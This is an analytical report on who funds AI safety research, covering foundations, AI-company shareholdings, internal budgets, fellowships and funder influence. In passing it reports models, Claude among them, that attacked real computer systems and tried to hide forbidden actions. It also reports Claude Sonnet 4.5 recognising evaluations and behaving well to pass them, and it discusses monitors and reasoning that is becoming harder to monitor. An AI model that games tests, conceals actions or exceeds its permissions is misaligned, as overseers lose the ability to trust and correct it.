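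European foundations pay much less, though Macroscopic's plan to give $100 million in 2026 would change that. Its AI safety interests include misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced systems. The Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic are also jointly offering about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Astralis's call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, lists Britain, France, Germany and the EU among the possible subjects. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million.

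The bulletin lists no EU-based foundation among the main funders. A European group that needs several million dollars from philanthropy will therefore usually have to persuade a donor in America or Switzerland. If American donors changed their priorities, British and EU groups would have few charitable alternatives at home, though they could still apply for public grants.

### A small circle with shared beliefs

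Critics often say that a small circle of people with similar beliefs sets the agenda, and the same names do keep appearing among these donors. Moskovitz and Tallinn both support Lightcone Commons, and some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers will make grants there. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), were recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, when it recommended $1.6 million for MIRI. Almost all of that came from the fund's freedom group, to which neither belonged, so the recommendation isn't evidence that they favoured their own institute.

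Shared beliefs may affect research more than personal connections. The head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, and one of the organization's teams now plans specifically for that possibility. A donor who expects this has less reason to pay for theoretical research that would take a decade. If several donors are wrong about the timing in the same way, they will all neglect the same research.

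Donors reply that nobody else would have paid for early, unfashionable work. This is largely convincing for the early years. When the Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017, few others made grants for AI safety, and many organisations got their first money from the fund. Coefficient's head of AI grantmaking argues that people who took seriously the possibility of powerful AI arriving soon look increasingly right.

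The reply is weaker now that governments have become major funders of safety research and foundations new to the field have begun to contribute. The Hewlett Foundation, for example, gave $3.4 million for a study of whether AI test scores reflect what people can do in a biology laboratory, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026). Schmidt Sciences' first grantees included Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

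This circle of donors also has less influence over universities than critics suggest. Most safety papers at the main 2026 conferences seem to come from people the donors don't fund. Independent non-profits depend on these donors much more, because they have no teaching income and often can't get ordinary research grants. Coefficient's view of the future can therefore determine which of their projects continue. Coefficient says its other AI teams spread their grants across different possible timelines, which should protect some of the slower work.

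## Charitable money held in AI company shares

The donors in the previous section gave about half a billion dollars to AI safety in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund hold shares worth about 400 times as much. Almost all of that wealth is still in shares, and neither has announced how much of it will go to safety research.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a charity and later set up a company to raise money from investors. When it restructured in October 2025, the charity became the OpenAI Foundation and kept about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The foundation also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI has probably reduced the foundation's percentage since then by selling new shares.

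The foundation appoints the company's directors, and the two boards have nearly the same members. At the restructuring, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The eighth, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, chaired the committee that can stop the release of a dangerous model. Most of the people who decide how much the foundation spends on outside safety research are therefore also responsible for the company's success.

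The foundation makes its safety grants through its AI Resilience programme, run by Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. By mid-2026 the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI*. It covers four areas: defences against engineered pandemics, the security of critical computer systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Only the third is mainly AI safety research. Zaremba wants that area to support independent bodies that evaluate models, public infrastructure for checking models in use, and alignment science.

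Zaremba's announcement did not list recipients or break down the $130 million among the four areas, so outsiders can't tell which grants, if any, went to research on model safety. An even split would give model safety about $33 million, roughly what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its causes in 2025. OpenAI's $7.5 million gift to Britain's Alignment Project was separate.

The foundation expected to spend more than $1 billion over the following year on several programmes, which also cover medical research and the effects of AI on jobs. That is under 1% of the stake's value in October 2025. It also plans to put $25 billion into AI resilience and the life sciences "in the years ahead". If OpenAI's value fell 80% from its October 2025 level, the whole stake would be worth $26 billion, and the planned $25 billion would use up nearly all of it.

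### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, at $83 each. A month earlier it had announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which it contributed 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company counting all the shares it might still have to issue to employees and others. Canelakes (2026) calculated in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that they were worth about $74 billion at the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November.

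The board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a baseline, but doesn't have to. Canelakes cites a report that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which would put the first step at $124.50 a share. On 4 December the price reached $124.17 before falling to $114.44 the same morning, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). At that first step, another 2% would be worth about $42 billion.

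These gifts cost Anthropic no cash when it makes them, because it issues new shares, which slightly reduces every other shareholder's stake in the company. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company had shown prospective investors a large non-cash expense connected with its giving.

The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company chose this form over a registered charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. American law requires a registered charity to use its assets for charitable purposes. An LLC's owner sets its purposes, so later management might be able to change them unless the fund's own rules prevent it. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts. By late November it had announced no timetable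 for paying money out and had promised to publish more about who would govern the fund.

Anthropic's suggested purposes for the fund do not include safety research. Its examples are large donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic writes that it keeps its safety and interpretability research inside the company because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit.

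That reasoning supports paying for some safety research from the fund. By Anthropic's own test, the company has little reason to do work in-house that has almost no commercial value, such as theory and negative results, and the fund would be a natural source of money for it. A grant to an outside research group would also count as a donation to a nonprofit, so nothing Anthropic has published rules it out.

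Anthropic has already committed money to outside causes, though mostly not to safety research. Canelakes lists $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. The first $500,000 of the San Francisco money went to a food bank, two groups that help people in poverty, and a toy drive. Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

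### Employee pledges and the founders' promise

Anthropic's employees may be a more likely source of money for safety research than the fund. About half of them take part in a programme that matches the shares they pledge to charity. The company gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. If a longer-serving employee pledges 1,000 shares, charity receives 4,000, worth about $350,000 at $87.64 a share.

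Canelakes reports an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would bring in another $53 billion from the company. At $87.64 a share, the total would be about $70 billion.

The company's matching shares carry no votes, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). A charity that kept them would gain or lose with Anthropic without any say in how it is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the shares generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an outsider. A charity should therefore have no special difficulty selling them.

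The third source is the seven founders, who have promised to give away 80% of their shares. Pollard values the pledged shares at $112 billion at the offer price, which works out to about $118 billion at $87.64. In its filing, the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they are not legally binding. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom.

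The founders and employees cannot yet move most of this money. Shareholders who owned stock before a listing usually agree to a lockup, a period when they may not sell. For most of Anthropic's holders, it lasts up to 180 days, until about 17 May 2027, and could end sooner after the company reports its first-quarter 2027 results. Many employees also cannot give away most of their shares before then. The founders' lockup lasts up to 365 days, until 18 November 2027, or until shortly after the third-quarter results, though the founders may be able to sell or give away some shares around the 180-day mark.

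| Source | Value | Earliest large payments | Announced for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | about $130 billion in October 2025 | grants under way | an unstated part of $130 million |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | no timetable | nothing |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and match | $70 billion | spring 2027 | nothing; employees choose |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $118 billion | from about May 2027, mostly by November 2027 | nothing; founders choose |

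The Anthropic figures in the table use the price of $87.64. The total of the value column would overstate safety funding, since most of these donors also have other interests. Pollard describes charities for global poverty and animal welfare preparing for the same money, and at least one Anthropic founder planned to give to a government savings programme for American children.

Still, safety research will probably get some of this money. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and whose members came to see AI as one of the most neglected risks. The longest-serving staff also get the better match. One percent of the $70 billion would be $700 million, twice what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety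 in 2025.

### What the share price does to a research budget

Anthropic has not announced a payout rate for the Public Benefit Fund or what portion would go to safety. As an illustration, if the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, the minimum that American law sets for most private foundations, the payout would be $3.7 billion a year at $87.64 a share. If the share price fell by 80%, the payout would be $0.74 billion.

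| Share price | Fund's value | 5% payout |
|---|---|---|
| $124.17, the record on 4 December | $105 billion | $5.3 billion |
| $87.64, the close on 23 November | $74 billion | $3.7 billion |
| $73.85, the low in late November | $63 billion | $3.1 billion |
| $17.53, an 80% fall from $87.64 | $15 billion | $0.74 billion |

AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives the late November low. The fund's value on paper rose by about $43 billion between that low and the record less than two weeks later. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to all causes since 2014.

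Large technology companies have come close to an 80% fall in value. Meta, the owner of Facebook, lost about three-quarters of its market value between September 2021 and November 2022. It later recovered, but a research group that depended on such shares could have closed before then.

If safety research got a tenth of the payout, it would receive $370 million a year at $87.64, slightly more than Coefficient committed in 2025. After the fall it would receive $74 million a year. Universities and nonprofits would have hired people on the larger budget, and most of those people would lose their funding at once.

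The fund could keep its spending steadier than its share price, but only by using up its shares faster. If it kept paying $3.7 billion a year after an 80% fall, it would run out in about four years unless the price recovered. Many endowments instead pay a percentage of their average value over several years. With a three-year average, the payout would fall to about $2.7 billion in the first year after the crash, $1.7 billion in the second and $0.74 billion in the third. That would give research groups two years to find other funding, although the first payment would take 18% of what the fund had left.

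*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing, notes that investors should expect no dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares or give them away to pay anything out. A 5% payout means parting with about 42 million shares a year, whatever their price. The public offering is 980 million shares, so ordinary yearly sales shouldn't disturb the market much.

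### Donors who own the same shares

Several established safety donors have also invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, was one of Anthropic's first investors, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. The share of Tallinn's wealth held in Anthropic is not public. Anthropic's stock market listing could let Tallinn give a good deal more, while a crash could cause another drop in the fund's grants like the one in 2024.

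Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, was another early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reports that a spokesperson told the New York Times that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. That removes a private motive to protect the company, but if the nonprofit still holds the shares, how much it can give depends on their price. Moskovitz's original wealth came from Facebook, now Meta, which also develops AI models.

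These connections make the number of donors a poor measure of how secure the field's funding is. A research group with grants from Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the OpenAI Foundation and a few Anthropic employees would have at least four donors, but one bad year for AI shares could reduce what all of them give. Other big donors could still give when FTX collapsed, but fewer would be able to step in after a general fall in AI shares.

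If AI shares crashed because progress had stalled, the world might need less safety research for a while. After a crash caused by a price war or a serious accident, it would need at least as much as before. Public grants would be especially valuable then, as long as the crash hadn't also led governments to cut their budgets.

Many employees will probably give through donor-advised funds. The donor puts shares or cash into an account at a charity, usually gets a tax deduction straight away, and recommends grants later. American law does not require the account to pay out a minimum amount each year. Anthropic works with companies that run these accounts, such as Daffy. It also put its own $50 million for San Francisco charities into a donor-advised fund, which is due to pay it out through 2027.

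A delay can be useful because the account can sell the shares without paying tax on the gain and keep the proceeds safe until a good project appears. That money might help researchers after a crash. But if the account keeps the shares, the money remains exposed to a crash, and a donor who is unsure what to support can wait for years. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, expects AI employees to give faster than earlier generations because they can already see AI's effects, though he has a business interest in that prediction. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Safety research already has too few people who can judge grants.

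### Paying for research that could lower the price

Owning shares gives a donor a reason to avoid some kinds of safety research. At $87.64 a share, each 1% fall in Anthropic's share price costs the Public Benefit Fund about $740 million. If the fund paid $10 million for a study that led a government to delay a new model, and the price fell by 1%, the fund would lose 74 times what it spent on the study. An employee who had pledged shares would have less to give, and a charity waiting for them would receive less.

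Researchers can have the same conflict of interest without any contact with the donor. A scientist who used to work at Anthropic may still own its shares, and a nonprofit that expects gifts of shares next spring benefits if their price is high. Either could choose a topic less awkward for the company without being told to. There is no direct evidence yet that this has changed anyone's research, and the large gifts haven't started.

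The conflict is sharpest over whether companies should pursue recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to build more capable ones with little human involvement. Mowshowitz considers this Anthropic's core business plan and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban. A convincing study showing that nobody can safely build AI this way would greatly benefit the public but could cost shareholders a lot of money.

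Some of the people best placed to do such work have also fallen out with Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers Adler knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to cause a fatal catastrophe. Donors whose money comes from Anthropic could easily see a grant to these critics as an attack on colleagues.

Shareholders have one strong reason to pay for safety research, because a serious accident could destroy much of a company's value. They gain from work that prevents accidents cheaply, such as better tests or ways to stop a model from deceiving its users, but much less from evidence that a whole line of products should be delayed. They may therefore pay generously for research on finding and fixing faults, and less willingly for research on whether to build a system at all.

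### Selling early, independent boards and gifts without conditions

Selling the shares early and diversifying would reduce both problems. If the fund sold half its holding at $87.64 a share and kept the proceeds in safe assets, an 80% fall in the share price would leave it with about $45 billion. A 5% payout would then be $2.2 billion, three times what it would be if the fund had sold nothing. The fund would also lose half as much from research that hurt the share price.

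But selling early is hard for these donors. The founders and most employees must wait for their lockups to end. The Public Benefit Fund holds nearly as many shares as Anthropic sold in its record offering, so selling them all quickly would probably push down the price. Selling also means giving up any later gains. If the fund had sold half its shares at the late November low, it would have missed a rise worth about $21 billion by 4 December. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation have arrangements that can add to charitable shareholdings rather than reduce them, since each can receive more shares for charitable use after the price has gone up.

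An independent board could approve research that the company's managers dislike. Anthropic has something close to one in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board and whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. When the economist Ben Bernanke joined, Anthropic listed the other members as Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The four have experience in economics, global health, national security and law. Anthropic argues that the usual ways of holding directors to account push them to put shareholders' financial interests first, which is partly why it created the trust.

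Anthropic has not announced any role for the trust in choosing the fund's grants, and the trust's power over the company is limited. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's terms without its members' consent (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023), though the required majority was designed to grow over time. Independent trustees can therefore resist ordinary pressure, but they might not survive a dispute that put most of the owners' money at stake.

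The OpenAI Foundation is less independent because its board has nearly the same members as the company's. Its legal duties come partly from an October 2025 agreement with American state attorneys general. If the structure made it hard to list the company at a good price, a critic quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change that agreement. A separate grants committee would protect outside researchers better than the present board can if its members held no OpenAI shares and its budget were fixed for several years.

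Once a research group has an unrestricted gift, the donor can't tell it to drop a study, and the group can publish what it likes. But the donor still chooses who gets a gift and whether to repeat it. A group that must ask for another gift next year may be almost as careful not to displease the donor as one with a restrictive contract.

A single large gift works better because a group that costs $5 million a year could live on a $100 million endowment that pays out 5%, without asking the donor again. To avoid depending on the share price, the group would have to receive cash or sell donated shares at once. If it kept $100 million in Anthropic shares and the price fell by 80%, the same payout rate would yield only $1 million a year, and the group would have to look for a new donor in the same year as other groups.

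## What AI companies pay for themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ their own safety researchers. The money comes from sales and investors, so these teams don't need approval from a legislature or a donor. But the managers who set their budgets also have products to sell, and can move people and chips from safety research to product work.

### Competing for people and chips

A safety team needs permission to hire and a share of the company's computing power, and the computing power is often harder to get. The same chips can serve customers, train the next model or run experiments, so safety researchers compete for them with paying customers and with colleagues who are trying to make models more capable.

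An experiment that uses 1,000 chips for 30 days costs about $2.2 million if each chip rents for $3 an hour. That is more than the largest award in the first cycle of DARPA's AI Forge. The real cost is higher when a company is short of chips and has to turn customers away or delay a model to run the experiment.

At OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, managers divided compute among research teams at quarterly budget meetings, according to Fortune's reporting at the time. A team that needed more between meetings had to ask senior managers, who had to weigh its project against other uses of the chips that month. Research that might produce useful results in five years is easy to postpone under those conditions.

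Some of what these teams do is product work. According to *Alignment*, Anthropic's page about the team of that name, its researchers study the risks of AI models and also design the personality of Claude, the company's assistant. In a profile of Anthropic, under the heading "Safety leads to sales", Fortune reports that business customers also want models whose answers someone can explain.

Companies also decide what their researchers may publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Such a rule protects commercial secrets, but it could also delay safety research, because a paper that explains how a leading model works may contain those secrets.

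### What the companies disclose

American accounting rules require listed companies to report their total research and development expense, but not how much of it pays for safety. The ten main points that Mowshowitz took from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing include $131 billion in hand, a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and about $800 billion in commitments to pay for compute, but no safety budget. Mowshowitz also thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety.

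One percent of Anthropic's cash is $1.3 billion, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026. Anthropic has promised compute suppliers far more money than it holds in cash, but it could still afford a much larger safety budget than any charity's.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research compute it uses for safety. Safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development driven by AI systems took about 12%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their compute.

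The 6% figure covers only eight days, so a single large experiment could have changed it. It is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. It probably includes safety work that makes Claude a better product, in which case the share for non-commercial safety research is lower.

Even so, 6% could be a lot of money. Epoch AI cites a projection that Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion in 2025, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. That implies costs of about $9.7 billion. If half of that paid for research compute, and 6% of that half went to safety, safety compute alone would have cost about $290 million. Coefficient committed $351 million in the same year, and the estimate based on Olson's headcount was $224 million for both staff and computing at four companies. The one-half share is a guess and the 6% comes from a different year,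 but the result suggests that estimates based on staff numbers can badly understate company spending.

Outsiders may eventually be able to check such figures. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers compute one of the easiest parts of AI research to verify. The company also plans to have evaluators from several independent organisations monitor these measures on its premises.

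OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to publish a comparable share. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reports one research and development total for the whole group. Members of Google DeepMind's main team for long-term AI risks wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, but these figures are hard to interpret without the size of the team.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), disclose enough for Epoch AI to split their spending into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else. Epoch AI couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs. These categories don't show what any of the three companies spends on safety.

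### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by that month to the effort over the four years.

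OpenAI promised the team a fixed amount of compute, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company grew. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023. The team would receive 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly. If the company was using 800 units a year by 2026, the team would receive less than 1% of its compute that year.

The team began to publish within months. In December 2023 it tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, as people may one day have to train systems more capable than themselves. The researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label training examples for the much stronger GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor, typically reaching a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but well short of its full ability. The same month, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt announced $10 million in grants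 for outside researchers working on similar problems.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months into the planned four-year project. OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Fortune reported a few days later that the team had never received anything close to 20%, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team. Managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests for extra chips. OpenAI had never made clear whether the team would get 5% a year, 20% every year, or small amounts at first and most of the compute near the end.

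OpenAI hasn't published the team's compute use, so the evidence consists of Leike's statement and anonymous accounts. Some of these accounts may come from people who left unhappy, but the accounts agree with one another. OpenAI could also argue that it still had three years to keep its promise. But once it had dissolved the team, outsiders couldn't tell whether the compute went to safety research elsewhere in the company.

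No contract backed the promise, so the researchers couldn't enforce it, but they could leave. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May to work on the same problem, and so did some former colleagues. A company that needs such people has a reason to keep its promises to them, though in this case that reason wasn't enough.

### Anthropic's interpretability team changes course

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it now favours research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its earlier, much longer-term aim was to explain a neural network completely, by breaking it down into parts that people can understand and describing how those parts work together to produce an answer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives several reasons for the change.

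People may soon learn less from reading what a model writes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a chance to spot bad intentions. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Researchers who can examine a model's internal activity may still catch a problem that never appears in the text.

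Anthropic also has incidents to investigate, because AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Interpretability tools can sometimes help explain such incidents by revealing what led the model to act as it did. Lindsey adds that alignment training often generalises poorly, so efforts to shape Claude's character may change its behaviour only in narrow settings.

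The last reason is that the old plan was going slowly. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into ordinary language has gone better. On its interpretability page, Anthropic describes one technique in which researchers train Claude to do the translation. Such tools already support the monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, though the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

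These are good safety reasons, and the team will continue some basic research on how models think and generalise. But the change also moves the team towards work that benefits Anthropic more. A monitor that catches Claude attacking someone's server protects Anthropic's customers and reputation within months, while a full theory of neural networks would help every company that builds them, perhaps ten years from now.

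Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. According to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and colleagues published in December 2025, the team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, extra models trained to break a network's activity down into simpler pieces. It had expected detectors built from these pieces to work better than others on unfamiliar data, but mostly they didn't. The team now ties its projects to a measurable task so it can tell sooner whether a method works. Nanda and colleagues thought that explaining a network almost completely was still far out of reach, but they didn't want everyone else to stop trying.

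In the comments, the researcher Richard Ngo objected that people usually can't say in advance how a major breakthrough will be useful. He argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted the effects of their theories, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Nelson made a similar point about basic research in 1959. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which can greatly reduce the risks from AI.

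Ngo also quoted Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research as saying that he spends most of his time thinking about fairly cheap measures that AI companies could take on a low safety budget. If that focus is common, companies' reluctance to spend also affects research they don't pay for.

### Who pays for the longer project now

Some of the work on fully explaining neural networks has moved to Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Cammarata, who works there, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the goal is closer than most researchers believe. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates, from early checks on the Chinese open-weight model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neurons have one main job, another 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained,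 when each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job. Researchers who knew each neuron's job might also still not know how billions of neurons combine to produce a decision. But if Cammarata is even roughly right, Anthropic and Google DeepMind scaled back the project just as it was becoming more practical.

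Goodfire's investors expect a return, so it too needs something to sell. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. If OpenAI bought Goodfire, the project would again depend on a single AI company's plans.

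Public funders could take over parts of the project. DARPA's AI Forge covers interpretability, but pays for only 12 months at a time. A European Research Council grant can last five years, which is long enough for a theorist, but doesn't buy much compute. Because Cammarata's methods work on open-weight models, university researchers can build on the methods without an AI company's permission. No funder appears to have taken on all of Anthropic's earlier plan.

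### Fellowships for outside researchers

AI companies also support researchers they don't employ. Their gifts to joint funds such as the Alignment Project pass through other organisations, but the companies run their own fellowships and credit schemes and choose who takes part.

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI (2026) offered fellows a monthly stipend, compute, credits for its models and a mentor from the company, but didn't state the amounts in its announcement. Fellows can work remotely or in Berkeley, California, at Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers. By the end, they should have produced a substantial piece of work, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for models).

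OpenAI's priorities for the fellowship include robustness, privacy, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse, and it prefers empirical projects. Fellows get no access to its internal systems, so they can test OpenAI's models much as a paying customer could, but they can't examine an unreleased model or check how the company trained it.

For the 2026 groups of its Fellows Program, Anthropic advertised pay of $3,850 a week for four months, plus about $15,000 a month for compute. This comes to roughly $65,000 in pay and $60,000 in compute per fellow. Fellows work full-time with a mentor from the company. They mostly use open-weight models and publicly available services, and Anthropic expects them to aim for a public result, such as a paper.

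Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe one result, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. Anthropic's researchers had invented a way to read which concepts a model represents partway through its work. Kola Ayonrinde, a fellow, led a project that made the readings more reliable, mainly by discarding the data that produced poor ones. The project released its code and a demonstration on an open-weight model, so anyone can use the method. Company researchers choose and supervise the fellows, so projects are likely to improve the company's own techniques, as this one did.

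A fellowship of four or five months suits this kind of project, but it is too short for someone who first has to learn a new branch of mathematics. Fellows also have to look for another job soon after starting, and many want one at the company. Anthropic reported that over 40% of its first group of fellows joined its staff full-time, so the fellowship is also a way to recruit. Fellows who hope to be hired may avoid projects that would annoy the people who make the offers.

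### What credits can and cannot buy

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, funds safety research with computing credits rather than salaries. Its grants provide up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for further training open-weight models. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests topics such as safeguards that survive attempts to remove them and ways to estimate the worst a model could do after its release. It says negative results on safeguards can help, an unusual position for a commercial funder. The company also invites projects on other safety topics.

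Schemes that give researchers access to companies' ordinary services are usually smaller. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits, enough for a student's experiment but not for a large test of AI agents. Anthropic has a similar programme for safety researchers and also publishes data on how people use Claude, linked from its *Societal Impacts* page. Independent researchers can study only the data that the company decides to release.

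Credits tie a project to the company that issued them. Suppose a team wants to run the same test on models from four companies, at $50,000 per model. If one company gives $50,000 in credits, the team still needs $150,000 in cash for the other three. The obvious way to save money is to test only the donor's model, even if the donor never asked for that.

Credits tie a team more closely to one company as the work goes on. The team writes software for that company's service, adjusts its instructions to how one model responds, and collects results that are comparable only with later results from the same model. Once the company retires the model, others can't repeat the experiment exactly. Customers also can't see a closed model's internal activity, so credits for it are of little use for most interpretability research.

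Thinking Machines' credits cause fewer problems of this kind, because another team with its own chips can download the same open-weight model and repeat the work. But like the computing that Nvidia promised Britain, the credits can't pay salaries.

### What only a company can offer

The best argument for company funding is that some of the most useful safety research needs an unreleased model and people who can act on the result. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Lindsey's team identified and subtracted a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%, according to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*.

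This work required a model that was not yet on sale, control over the model's internal activity, and colleagues who were deciding whether to release it, so an outside researcher with credits could not have done it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about Google DeepMind's change of approach, Nanda adds that interpretability researchers needed much more capable models before they could produce results this useful. A university might wait months for comparable access and would then need millions of dollars of compute.

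Companies can also use a result within weeks. If a safety team finds a better way to detect deception, its colleagues can add it to the next model or to a monitor that checks the company's agents every day. When the result comes from a university, someone at a company first has to read the paper and find time to try the method.

The same closeness makes it harder for outsiders to check the work. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore have to trust the conclusions without seeing the main evidence for them, though Anthropic may well be right, and publishing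 the information could have made everyone less safe.

Commercial priorities also limit which findings a company will act on. Managers and shareholders have more reason to fix a fault than to slow development while rivals continue. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators whether or not its rivals do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

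## How payers influence research, and what limits it

A payer can influence a study when researchers choose the question and method, get access to models or data, agree a timetable, publish, or apply for the next grant. Studies of drug and tobacco research have measured some of this influence. There is less evidence on AI, and most of it covers who has ties to companies rather than how those ties affect results.

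### From the question to the next grant

Suppose a university team wants to test whether a company's new model can help a beginner break into a hospital's computers. A funder can exclude this research in its call for proposals, as the AI Safety Fund did for work on models that companies had not yet deployed. Researchers then don't apply, so the funder never has to refuse them. If the team finds money elsewhere, it still needs access to the model, and the company may provide a version with every safeguard switched on. Tests on that version show how the product behaves for ordinary customers, but not what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards.

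The choice of method can change a study's result even when every reported number is true. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in one attempt out of 50. A research team has an 18% chance of seeing at least one success in ten attempts, compared with 87% in 100 attempts. A payer who pays for only ten attempts will usually get a reassuring report.

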